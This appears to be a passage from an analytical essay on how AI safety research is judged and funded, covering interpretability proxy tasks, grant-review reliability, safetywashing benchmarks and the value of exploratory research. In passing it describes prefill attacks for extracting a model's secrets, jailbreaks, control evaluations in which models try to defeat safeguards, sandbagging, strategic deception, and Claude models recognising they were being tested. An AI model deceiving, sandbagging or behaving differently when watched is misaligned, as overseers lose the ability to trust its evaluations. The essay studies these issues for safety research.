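Its example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, published that month, which translates a model's activations into readable text. Its developers admit that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation, and that the translator could describe structure that isn't there. The essay concludes that the tool may fail on both scoreboards. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on the tool, but it's weak evidence that measurement crowds out understanding, because the essay doesn't identify any better explanatory work that researchers dropped to build it. A well-chosen proxy task might also expose the fault. For example, researchers could give a model a secret and check whether the translator reports that secret or makes one up.

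DeepMind's team had already answered part of the objection by saying that a proxy task can be any prediction that follows from an explanation and could turn out to be wrong. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, removing that direction should make the model comply with harmful ones. Auditing games like the one at Anthropic are also tests of understanding.

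A project by Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, which the team supervised, shows how this works when nobody fixes the task in advance. They compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from and found that the two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. When they let the base model continue from "Wait", it was decent at backtracking. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at judging when to do so. To test this, they let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The experiment's purpose was to test an explanation, so it hardly matters whether a simpler method could have done the same.

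The team therefore sets different standards for two kinds of contribution. Researchers who claim to have a better method must compare it with simple alternatives, while those who claim to understand something mainly need a nontrivial prediction. This answers the essay's concern for the second kind of work. But the team also thinks that most safety-relevant contributions from interpretability are about method, since findings about today's models are rarely useful in themselves. On that view, most projects will have to compete with simple alternatives, and the essay's concern still applies to them.

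Some researchers wouldn't accept that understanding a system and being able to predict or control it are separate measures of progress. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats explanations as useful models for predicting, manipulating and controlling a system, and doubts that there is one true account to find. On that view, a researcher who can't predict or change anything hasn't understood much. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, argues nearly the opposite, that questions about how machines think deserve study even with no practical use in view. The field hasn't settled on the pragmatic approach either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, counts it as one of six research programmes, although the count doesn't show how many people or how much money each one has.

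### The links that a proxy can't test

Researchers can also fool themselves with a proxy task. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team advises researchers to attack their own results regularly, try them on different data, and change the task when it stops tracking the North Star. This advice depends on researchers noticing when a proxy fails, and those who have spent months improving a score have an incentive to overlook it.

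A method that works on today's models may also work less well on future ones. In a prefill attack, a researcher writes the beginning of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. The team reports that this works very well for extracting secrets. A commenter on its post suspected that it works because current models don't try to detect it, and expected it to become less effective as models get smarter. The commenter suggested testing methods on models that researchers have deliberately taught about such attacks. The team replied that artificial models are good for testing a specific behavior that researchers expect, but that a real model is better whenever it shows the problem by itself, as Sonnet 4.5 did.

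The team thinks some problems don't have a good enough proxy yet. For example, future models might reason in lists of numbers instead of text. The team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but it is so unsure what they will look like that it finds the problem hard to study productively. In such cases it usually prefers to wait, though this means the research will start late if the models arrive suddenly. The team can accept this risk more easily because it gives most weight to work that will have an impact within two to five years, when it expects dangerous systems to look roughly like current ones.

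Even an excellent proxy tests only whether the method works. In the auditing example, the chance that the developer uses the method, acts on the finding and so averts the harm is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.15. The stronger of the two proxy results above would raise the whole route's chance of success from 0.045 to about 0.10. Even proof that the method will work on every future model would raise it only to 0.15.

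The Sonnet 4.5 case gives a little evidence about those other links. Anthropic used the method on its own model before a release and published the unflattering result. It also recommended that audits of model internals become standard in pre-release evaluation. But the steered model was no worse than one Anthropic had already released, so Anthropic had no reason to hold back the release, and nobody learned what the company would have done with a worse result.

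Anthropic handled the problem differently with a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5. According to its system card, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Haiku 4.5 also recognised that it was being tested in a set of extreme scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. Anthropic decided not to report the full results because it didn't trust them to represent what the model would do in a real situation. This kept a misleadingly good score out of the report but gave outsiders less information about the model.

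## What funders ask for and how reliably reviewers judge it

Researchers can use a proxy task to find out whether a method works. A funder usually has to decide before anyone has built the method, so it relies on an argument, either the applicant's or its own, for each step from the research to its intended impact.

Six organisations' calls and guides do not make a full written route to impact a condition of funding. *Our grantmaking process* describes how the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund scored applications as of mid-2025. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, published its *Request for Proposals* in 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the first phase of its Systemic AI Safety Grants before it took its present name in February 2025. Thinking Machines, an AI company, issued its *Safety Research Grants* call in 2026. The Foresight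 Institute, a non-profit, offers $4.5–5.5 million a year for underexplored approaches to AI safety. AI Safety Camp is a programme in which research leads recruit small teams.

| Organisation | Does the applicant have to state a route? | What the organisation goes by |
|---|---|---|
| ARM Fund | No, but it prefers applicants who have a clear one | One overall score, with a clear theory of change first among six listed factors |
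| Open Philanthropy | Only if its evaluators ask | 21 research areas of its own, with a description of what it wants in each |
| AISI | Not mentioned in the announcement | Its own three goals and some suggested topics |
| Thinking Machines | No | Relevance, feasibility, valid measurements, simplicity and generality |
| Foresight Institute | Not mentioned | Its own focus areas, and the chance of a large impact if AGI arrives soon |
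| AI Safety Camp | Optional, as a suggested question | A project plan, with a separate heading for possible harms |

ARM Fund comes closest to requiring a theory of impact. It prefers applicants with "a concrete vision in mind" for how their work could reduce AI risk, though it will also fund a vaguer case that looks good enough. One fund manager assesses each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and other managers add their scores. The average has to pass a threshold, which the fund says is between 2.5 and 3. The theory of change isn't scored separately, so a strong track record can make up for a weak theory. The managers themselves look for harms, including work that speeds up AI progress or could be used for safetywashing.

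AI Safety Camp does roughly the reverse. Its proposal template has a separate heading for possible harms, and puts the theory of change in a list of questions for people who are "unsure what to write". The list also covers what has to be true of AGI and human society for the theory to work, a question most published theories of change don't address. The organisers offer to help applicants improve unfinished drafts, so someone who has never written a theory of change can learn to do it while applying.

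Thinking Machines asks for a one-page summary and promises to review it within a week of the deadline. Its reviewers judge how directly a proposal addresses important problems in model safety, but must decide for themselves which problems are important. Two other criteria cover parts of a route to impact under different names. For proposals about evaluations, reviewers consider whether the metrics measure what they are meant to, which is close to DeepMind's criterion for a proxy task. They also consider how easily other people could reproduce a method and apply it elsewhere, which affects how likely people are to use it.

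The Foresight Institute accepts much longer routes to impact, because it often backs speculative projects that could significantly reduce existential risk. One project it lists would develop an X-ray method for mapping the human brain. The researcher reasons that this could advance understanding of processes such as empathy and decision making, and so help people design AI that is better aligned with human interests. Even if the method works, somebody still has to make the maps, learn about empathy from them, use what they learn to design AI, and persuade a developer to adopt the design. The project summary doesn't identify anyone who would do these things.

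### Asking for a route or supplying one

When a funder asks for a route to impact, the applicant has to work it out. A physicist who wants to build deception probes has to find out who approves new models at AI companies, how long approval takes and who else is building probes. People who already work in AI safety know this or can ask a colleague. They also know the expected vocabulary, such as "sandbagging" for a model that underperforms on purpose in a test. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, expect reviewers to differ less over a proposal that explicitly matches its aims to the published criteria. This is easiest for someone who has seen successful proposals, so a newcomer with a better experiment could still write a worse application. We can only guess how often this changes who gets a safety grant, but a funder could check by comparing the success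 rates of newcomers and insiders with similar track records.

Open Philanthropy took over most of this work in its 2025 call, on which it expected to spend roughly $40 million. It starred the eight research areas it liked best and marked three where it would set a high bar. Applicants could start with 300 words, and the call encouraged people who had "barely thought about" the topics to apply. Evaluators might later ask applicants to connect their project to one of two motivations: keeping AI agents near human level under control, or finding safety techniques that still work on systems far beyond human level.

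Open Philanthropy's (2025) longer guide to the areas shows how much reasoning this saves applicants. In the area on jailbreaks, the funder wants cases where a model competently pursues a goal that its developers tried to forbid, not cases where it misunderstands or makes a mistake, because it expects developers to fix incompetent failures anyway as they make models more capable. A newcomer might not think of that argument. The funder also took a position in the dispute over interpretability. It notes that interpretability methods have rarely beaten methods that don't look inside the model, so it starred practical applications but not the search for features, and it asked for alternatives to SAEs.

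The routes Open Philanthropy supplied are incomplete, though. One starred area is control evaluations, which test safeguards by having a model try to defeat them. The guide covers the threat and three things every proposal should include, but it doesn't identify which developers would run these evaluations or what they would do differently after a bad result. If nobody asks the applicant about those steps either, they may go unexamined unless the evaluators work through them in private.

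This part of the route is easier for AISI because it is close to the people who would use the results. It studies AI risks to inform decisions by governments and policymakers, and one goal of the first phase was to identify measures it could promote in later phases. An applicant studying AI in hospitals could reasonably name the institute as the user, but she would still have to explain which decision the research would change.

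When a funder supplies the route, many projects can also fail for the same reason, like the entries on Nanda's list that need the same tools. If ten projects depend on one premise that has a 50% chance of being true, there is at least a 50% chance that none of them helps. If they depended on ten unrelated premises with the same chance, all ten would be false only about once in a thousand times. A funder can accept the extra risk if its premises are much better than the applicants' would be, but Open Philanthropy says its own list is biased towards areas that its evaluators know and isn't meant to cover the objectively most important ones.

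The funder would consider projects off the list but gave priority to those on it. Two of the three areas with a high bar were conceptual research on AI risk and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Applicants in these areas would be the most likely to argue that the list was wrong. The guide doesn't put the high-bar mark on the new approaches, though, so it's unclear how high the bar was for them.

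### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers have to judge the route to impact, whoever writes it. Much of the evidence on how consistently they judge proposals comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The reviewers didn't agree about the applications' quality in their scores or written critiques. They also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score, so two reviewers could identify the same weakness and still rate the proposal differently. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed.

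The 25 applications were all good ones that NIH had eventually funded, which probably made reviewers look less reliable than they are. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee showed this effect in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, using 72 applications to a different biomedical programme, each scored by three reviewers. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, so 1 would mean that reviewers always agree. Across all 72 applications, reliability was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the statistical method. Among only the top few, it was often close to zero because those applications were so similar.

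But a funder that can support one application in ten has to choose among the good ones, where reviewers agree least. Agreement can also be poor when the pool includes weak proposals. When 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which NIH had funded, they agreed little on any part of the official rubric, including the overall impact score, which counts most.

Discussion can bring a panel's reviewers into agreement without bringing them closer to what another panel would decide. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, reported results from the same project on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05.

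ARM Fund may have a similar problem, because its other managers can read the first manager's assessment before they give their own scores. Their agreement is then only weak evidence that the assessment was right. They could make their scores more informative by scoring before they read it.

The largest of these datasets comes from Norway. Hesselberg and colleagues started with 134,991 reviews from four research funders, of which 89,284 were complete enough for their main analysis. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29. Averaging several independent reviews helps, and a standard formula shows by how much. If one review has reliability $r$, the average of $k$ reviews has reliability

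$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With three reviewers, the minimum at the Foresight Institute, this gives a reliability of 0.40 to 0.55. Researchers usually call 0.75 "good", and Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that the Norwegian funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach it. Few funders can afford that. If safety reviewers are about as consistent as the Norwegian ones, a ranking of proposals by three of them depends a lot on luck.

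The Norwegian data give little support for choosing better reviewers as a way to reduce disagreement. Reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed about 15% more than the others, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Experts may notice real problems that generalists miss, or funders may send them the hardest cases. Stable differences between strict and lenient reviewers made up only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, so training reviewers to use the scale the same way wouldn't change much either. More than half of the variation was specific to a particular reviewer reading a particular application, or was noise.

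A written route to impact might help a little. Hesselberg and colleagues think clearer criteria and more structured forms are among the more promising changes, but they expect only incremental gains. A funder could go further and have reviewers score each link in the route separately. According to earlier research that Erosheva and colleagues cite, reviewers agree no better, and sometimes worse, on specific criteria such as originality or methodology than on overall merit. Separate scores would therefore probably not increase agreement, but they would show where reviewers disagree, which is useful in a field where estimates of the same risk differ as widely as Carlsmith's and Soares's.

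Disagreement among reviewers can also be useful. ARM Fund welcomes managers with different views of the dangers, and it is willing to back projects that will probably fail but would be very valuable if they succeeded. However, its scoring rule, as described, works against such projects by favouring proposals that every manager likes moderately over those that one manager thinks are outstanding. If one manager gives a proposal +5 and two give it +1, its average is 2.33 and it fails even at a threshold of 2.5. A proposal that all three rate +3 passes. The fund may make exceptions.

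### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers who disagree with each other can still be right on average. NIH's records make it possible to check this, because papers and patents acknowledge the grants that paid for them. The check covers 137,215 research grants that NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. Among grants in the same field and year, whose applicants had similar publications, past grants, career stage and institutions, a review score one standard deviation worse predicted:

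- 7% fewer publications;
- 15% fewer citations;
- 19% fewer papers among the 1% most cited of their year;
- 14% fewer patents that built on the work.

The reviewers therefore learned something from the proposals that they couldn't have learned from the applicants' CVs. They were best at recognising the most influential work. For papers in the top 0.1%, the difference was 22%. They showed no skill at screening out projects that led to rarely cited papers.

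These differences are averages over a very large number of grants and are a poor guide to any single one. The average grant led to 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 43 citations, while the standard deviation between grants was 574. Among applications with scores in the top 20 percentiles, the score accounted for only about 1% of the variation in output. Hesselberg and colleagues quote a literature review that calls peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". The data also cover only funded grants, so they can't show how many good projects NIH rejected.

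In AI safety too, knowledgeable people who read a proposal can probably tell a little about whether the research will succeed as research. NIH reviewers were judging scientific and technical merit, and later citations are a reasonable, if imperfect, measure of that. A safety reviewer who assesses a route to impact also has to judge whether a company will use the result, act on it and so avert a catastrophe. Papers about deception probes attract citations, but nobody can count averted catastrophes, so nobody can check the whole score against the outcome it is supposed to predict.

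One of ARM Fund's grants shows what a safety funder can learn by looking back. While working for another fund, its team was the first to pay for Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders doubted the value of that kind of public communication. ARM Fund now counts this among its better grants because the videos have reached hundreds of thousands of new people with accurate messages. That is good evidence that people watch the videos, but the fund doesn't trace what viewers did next, which is the harder part of the path to impact. The assessment is also the fund's opinion of its own decision.

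Several links in a theory of impact can be checked within a few years. For the student's probe, a funder could find out whether it worked on the next model, whether a company ran it before a release and whether the result changed anyone's mind. Reviewers could give a probability for each of these when they score the application, and the funder could later compare the forecasts with what happened. The funder should also follow some rejected applicants, since the results of those who found money elsewhere would show what the reviewers had missed.

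Even then, one funder would probably have too few grants to learn much about its scores. If the scores predict results as weakly as NIH's do among good applications, the funder would need about 1,000 grants with known results to have an 80% chance of detecting any relationship. Open Philanthropy's $40 million would have paid for at most 800 grants, even at $50,000 each, the bottom of its usual range. Safety funders would have to pool their records, which they could do only if they asked their reviewers the same questions.

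## Whether a stated route separates substantive from cosmetic work

Until funders pool such records, reviewers mostly have to judge a project by what its applicant writes. Some people hope that this is enough to expose safetywashing, because someone whose work does nothing for safety should struggle to explain how it helps. Their argument has three premises:

1. Substantive work, which really lowers the chance of catastrophe, does so by some route.
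2. The people who do substantive work can state that route.
3. The people who do cosmetic work can't produce a plausible one.

If all of them were true, a funder could back every applicant who has a plausible statement, reject the rest and make no mistakes.

### Testing the premises

Substantive work has a route almost by definition, since something has to cause the reduction in risk. But the route may not exist when the research starts. It may depend on a law that nobody has passed or a kind of model that nobody has trained, or it may run through the people a project trains, who Dafoe thinks account for most of the value of governance research. So a reviewer can accept that substantive work has a route and still be unable to identify one.

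Good researchers can't always state their route to impact. When Rohin Shah analysed how audits could help, he left out an effect on racing that he later thought important. If an expert can miss a route while looking for one, the lack of a stated route is only weak evidence against a project.

A funder who worries about safetywashing depends most on the premise that cosmetic work can't produce a plausible route to impact. Suppose half of all applicants do substantive work, and 80% of those can state a plausible route. If 10% of the other applicants can too, stating one raises the chance that an applicant's work is substantive from 50% to 89%. If 60% of them can, the chance rises only to 57%. Nobody has measured the real numbers in AI safety, but UK research funders and a large machine learning conference have both required researchers to write about the impact of their work, and other researchers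 have studied what they wrote.

### Pathways to Impact

In 2009 the UK research councils, which fund research with public money, introduced a requirement called Pathways to Impact. According to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*, applicants wrote a two-page plan for engaging with users outside academia and a summary of up to 4,000 characters about who would benefit and how. Applicants who saw no route to impact could use the space to explain why, though the councils expected this only in a few exceptional cases.

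In *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact?*, Chubb and Watermeyer (2017) spoke to 50 academics in the UK and Australia, where funders had a similar rule, about writing these statements. Some described them as "made up stories". One British professor said, "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies." Another didn't believe such a statement but said it would help get the money. An Australian professor thought that anyone too ethical to play along would get into trouble with their university. Others drew a line between lying and telling an imaginative story about where the research might lead.

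*Impact sensationalism* (2016), Chubb and Watermeyer's summary of their work, includes a reply from Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council. He said that a few proposals went too far, that most were accurate, and that expert reviewers can tell plausible claims from fictitious ones. He may be right about crude exaggerations, but skilled ones look like accurate statements, and a funder can count only the exaggerations its reviewers catch. Interviews with 50 people about their own profession can't show how common embellishment was either.

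The interviews show that a funder's demand for a route to impact can lead good researchers to write one they don't believe in. They don't show that bad projects won money, since the professor who told lies to do basic science may have been doing excellent work.

On 26 January 2020 the government confirmed that it would drop the requirement, and the change took effect on 1 March. The government described the statements as a demand to "precisely forecast" the long-term benefits of unpredictable projects, a description that a commentator in Research Professional News didn't recognise. But UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that now includes the research councils, said the statements were of little use in funding decisions, according to the University of Westminster's *What we know about changes to Impact in UKRI proposals*. UKRI's reason is more damaging to the standard, because a stated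 route should help funders choose. UKRI may have found the statements too similar to tell apart, or reviewers may have ignored them.

UKRI still credited the requirement with "driving a culture change" and kept impact among its criteria. The University of Cambridge (2020) told its staff that applicants now had to cover impact in the main case for their research. A requirement can therefore be useful for making researchers think about users even when it doesn't help sort good projects from bad ones.

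### The NeurIPS impact statements

In 2020, NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, required every paper to include a "broader impact" statement discussing both positive and negative consequences for society. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) found the official guidance sparse and partly contradictory. The conference told authors that it wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its statement, but also that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. Authors who foresaw no consequences could say so in one sentence.

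Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words long, and about 10% of papers effectively opted out. Opt-outs were most common in theory (25%) and optimisation (24%), compared with 2% in applied work. Statements contained an average of 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 related to "negative". The longest statement, at 4,337 words, came with OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, so a researcher who wrote at length about consequences wasn't necessarily doing safety work.

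Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely. Some authors worked through a specific case, such as parole decisions. Others named a broad field that their method might affect without explaining how, and some left out negative consequences. In a separate survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference, respondents called the statement a "burden", and the majority had spent less than two hours on it.

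The conference also had an ethics review with more power over papers. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), reviewers sent only 13 technically strong papers to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise their statements or remove problematic datasets.

In 2021 the organisers replaced the compulsory section with a checklist. In one item, authors report whether they discussed potential negative impacts, which they can do anywhere in the paper. The organisers said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. Ashurst and colleagues thought the 2020 experiment had suffered from weak incentives and unclear expectations, and that one year with so little guidance couldn't show its full potential.

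The NeurIPS statements are weaker evidence about theories of impact than the UK ones, because authors were describing consequences of any kind, not how their work would avert a harm. They still help explain the UK results. British applicants thought their funding might depend on the statement, and some embellished it. NeurIPS authors knew that a poor statement wouldn't get their paper rejected, and many wrote something short and vague. A safety funder that gives the stated route more weight should expect applicants to be less vague but to make more things up.

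### Checking the measurement instead of the statement

Judging what researchers measured, rather than what they wrote, avoids some of this. The usual evidence of progress in AI is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking whether scores on a safety benchmark simply rise as models become more generally capable. If they do, a developer can train a bigger model and present the better score as progress on safety.

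They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. From the standardised scores $B_{ij}$ of model $i$ on test $j$, they found the weights $v_j$ for which the weighted total varies most between models:

$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\, v_j$$

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores. They then ranked the models by this number and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 100% means the same order and −100% the reverse. They counted anything under 40% as low. For comparison, two tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5%.

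| Safety benchmark (a higher score means safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| QuALITY: questions about long texts, for research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS: recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench: giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval: treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
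| Automated jailbreaks: resisting attempts to bypass safeguards | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy: not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP: lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. They may still measure something that matters, since it is better for a model to repeat fewer falsehoods. But if the next model will score higher anyway, research that raises the score has probably only brought the improvement forward.

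The choice of metric can decide whether a benchmark passes. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, can be split into two parts. For answers given with confidence $c$, of which a share $p$ are right, it is

$$(p - c)^2 + p(1 - p)$$

and lower is better. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. A model that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time is no better calibrated, but it scores 0.0475 because it knows more. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A measure based on only the first part had a 20.1% correlation.

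Ren and colleagues also give a reason to think cosmetic work can have a plausible route. For most areas, they wrote out the usual arguments for and against the work being distinct from capabilities research, and concluded that neither set predicted the measurements. Benchmarks for alignment research, for example, tracked capability, even though its supporters draw a reasonable-sounding distinction between what an AI can do and how well people can direct it. This isn't a fair test of the supporters' arguments, because Ren and colleagues, who are critics, wrote the summaries and labelled them "dubious".

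A high correlation is also weak evidence about a method tested on a single model. If a new training technique raises one model's TruthfulQA score without improving the model's general ability, the technique has done something that scaling didn't. Ren and colleagues accept this in principle but think such rules about how to use a benchmark stop working once it becomes popular. For example, the bias test BBQ includes some questions only as a comparison. Ren and colleagues complain that Google DeepMind reported results on them as a safety metric, although those scores had a 76.8% correlation with capability. A low correlation is even weaker evidence, since random scores would also have a low correlation with capability.

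These are early results, from models much weaker than today's. Several groups have since revisited the question, with mixed results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to others with the same label, although more capable models did worse on the privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks. The BBQ accuracy score, often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, behaved more like a test of reasoning. But benchmarks also resembled each other when a language model graded the answers, and this predicted similarity better than the safety concept did, so some of the correlations may reflect how researchers score a test rather than what it measures.

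Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four benchmarks for AI agents, which act through software tools. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are safe. The researchers found that a model that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 real models on the headline score. Ren's check wouldn't necessarily catch this, because always giving the same answer takes no capability. The correlations were also unstable. For example, the correlation between the share of harmless records a model judged correctly and its score on a general knowledge test was 0.85 among the first nine models and 0.16 among 20. Ren's panel of 26 models was larger, but still too small to make its exact percentages reliable.

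*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, is more encouraging for safety research. It concludes that capability and safety improve only partly together, and that training aimed at safety reduced vulnerability substantially more than greater capability alone would predict. Ren's check is meant to find gains of this kind. It works best on a particular claim of progress. It can't sort whole projects as substantive or cosmetic, and it covers only projects that produce a score.

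### Hard cases

Training on people's ratings of a model's answers began partly as safety research. Its supporters could state a good route to impact. People can't write down everything they want from an AI system, but they can recognise it, and companies would adopt a method that teaches it to models. Companies did adopt the method, because it also makes chatbots pleasant enough to sell. The case for safety looks poor by Ren's check, since the two benchmarks of human preference correlated 79% and 62% with capability. But resistance to jailbreaks didn't increase with capability, and Wang and colleagues found that models with similar general knowledge differed in safety depending on which company made them. They don't claim to know the cause, though differences in training are an obvious candidate.

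The statement can't settle this case, because both sides could accept every step in it and would still disagree about the counterfactual effect and about the harm of speeding up a profitable industry, which Segerie would insist on counting. A narrower claim is easier to judge. A researcher could say that a new version of the training halves how often a model helps with harmful requests, while its general ability stays the same. She would also have to show that the model doesn't refuse more harmless requests, because Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too. The work would be substantive if this result held up, but cosmetic if it offered a preference score as evidence of safety instead.

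An evaluation of dangerous capabilities may not reduce risk if nobody has to act on the result. Suppose a team measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the company publishes the result but releases the model whatever it is. The measurement may still be excellent. On WMDP, a test of this kind, more capable models were rated less safe, so a company couldn't improve its score by using a bigger model. Similarly, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that GPT-5 may come out as less safe than the much older GPT-2 because GPT-2 couldn't design a weapon.

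Asking for a route works well here because the team can name the threat and the result, but not a decision the result would affect. It might answer that a regulator can't require a test that doesn't exist. That is a real route, though it has a different user and takes longer. The team should then name the regulator and the rule, so the reader can ask whether anyone is writing such a rule. If the team can't answer, the evaluation is cosmetic in its present use, even though the team did nothing wrong. The company could make it substantive immediately by committing to a threshold at which it won't release the model.

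The standard works worst for a useful tool released without a stated route. For example, a programmer might publish a free library that makes recording a model's internal activations ten times faster, with a page of instructions and no mention of catastrophe. Within a year, several teams might be using it to build deception probes. A funder who required a stated route would have turned the programmer down, even though a flowery statement wouldn't have improved the library.

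Other people can write the route afterwards. A reviewer can ask the teams what they used the library for and what they would have done without it. The answers could still be unfavourable, for example if most of the teams were speeding up ordinary product development.

### What makes a statement costly to fake

In all three cases, the useful information came from something other people could check. A researcher can invent a story in an afternoon, but some parts of a statement are harder to invent.

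A stated route is easier to check if it names a specific user, such as the head of a particular release team, instead of "AI developers". The reviewer can ask her whether she wants the deception probe, how accurate it would need to be, and who makes the decision, and her answers may contradict the applicant's. A friendly letter of support isn't enough, because it takes almost no effort to write. An agreement to spend a week of her team's time on a trial is better evidence.

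The applicant could make a prediction with a date, such as that a probe trained on one version of the model will catch at least 80% of staged lies by the next version, at a stated rate of false alarms, within 18 months. An applicant who makes this prediction without believing it risks being visibly wrong. Reviewers have to watch for predictions that would come true without the research. Ren and colleagues want the creators of new safety benchmarks to report how closely scores track capability. A funder could use the same figure to tell whether a promised improvement needs any research.

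The applicant might agree to drop the probe and return the unspent money if the probe falls below 60% on the new version. Someone who only wants funding for work she would do anyway has a reason to avoid such a promise. The stopping condition has to be a result that could plausibly happen, and someone other than the applicant should decide whether it has.

Without a later public check, the other three lose most of their force. The UK kept such a check when it dropped the advance statements. Evidence of impact counted for 25% of the result in its national assessment of university research in 2021, up from 20% in 2014, according to the University of Bath's *Future of Impact in UKRI applications*. A safety funder could publish each project's original prediction beside its outcome, including for failed projects, so that applicants can't show only their successes. Outsiders can do some of this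 without permission. Desai and colleagues have released their models' answers and scores, so the maker of a new benchmark can test it against 56 others at relatively low cost.

Requiring stricter statements also excludes more good work. Suppose there are equal numbers of substantive and cosmetic projects, and half of the substantive ones and 10% of the cosmetic ones could supply all four parts. A complete statement would raise the chance that a project is substantive from 50% to 83%, but an incomplete one would lower it only to 36%. A funder who rejected every project with an incomplete statement would reject half of the substantive work. The probe project can supply all four parts because its author already knows what she is building and for whom.

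## Whether the requirement penalizes exploratory research

A researcher following a puzzle without knowing where it leads can't write a complete theory-of-impact statement, because she can't say who will use her results or when. Richard Ngo, who has written a lot about AI alignment, thinks people following puzzles are the most likely to make the most important discoveries.

### Ngo's objection

Ngo first made this argument in 2023, in reply to Segerie's critique of interpretability. He thought Segerie was using the wrong kind of reasoning for novel science, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that people can hardly imagine beforehand. He argued that nobody could have described the applications of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical use. Ngo thought interpretability was the best bet for a principled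 understanding of how deep learning works, and that this was enough to recommend it. But he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably working on it.

He also thought that alignment researchers rely too much on backward chaining and too little on forward chaining, and that most machine learning researchers make the opposite mistake. In the deception example, a researcher who chains backward starts from people losing control of a model, asks which decision could prevent that, then asks what evidence would change the decision, and arrives at a probe. She knows why her experiment matters, but it may be one that nobody can run yet. A researcher who chains forward starts from something she can already test. She might notice that a model invents biographies for some obscure people and admits ignorance about others, and look for what differs inside the model. She gets constant feedback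 and can use each result to choose the next experiment, but nothing steers her towards a result that a safety team could use.

Ngo made a stronger version of the objection in a December 2025 comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He was sceptical of choosing research by its theory of change, the researcher's comparative advantage or whether it will pay off within ten years. He expected such reasoning to steer people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. In what he called a provocative version of the claim, he wrote that it is "nearly impossible" to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had developed their theories, and considering only plans that would work within a decade.

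Ngo's later comment is also about ambition. He thought a generation of safety researchers no longer hoped to solve alignment, and that most of the field was in effect working towards a persuasive memo for politicians. He considered the DeepMind team's work more principled, but another step in the same direction.

The objection has four premises:

1. Nobody can foresee the uses of the most important discoveries.
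2. Making advanced AI safe requires discoveries like these.
3. The demand for a route makes funders reject such work or makes researchers stop attempting it.
4. The lost work is worth more than the work that replaces it.

### Foreseeing the uses of a discovery

Ngo's examples are all of people who succeeded, and almost nobody remembers those who followed their curiosity and found nothing. Suppose 1,000 researchers each pursue a puzzle without any use in mind, and ten of them make a great discovery. Even if none of those ten discoveries had a foreseeable use, 99% of the projects produced no great discovery. Ngo's examples support the claim about foreseeable use, but a funder needs to know how often exploration succeeds, which requires counting the failures too.

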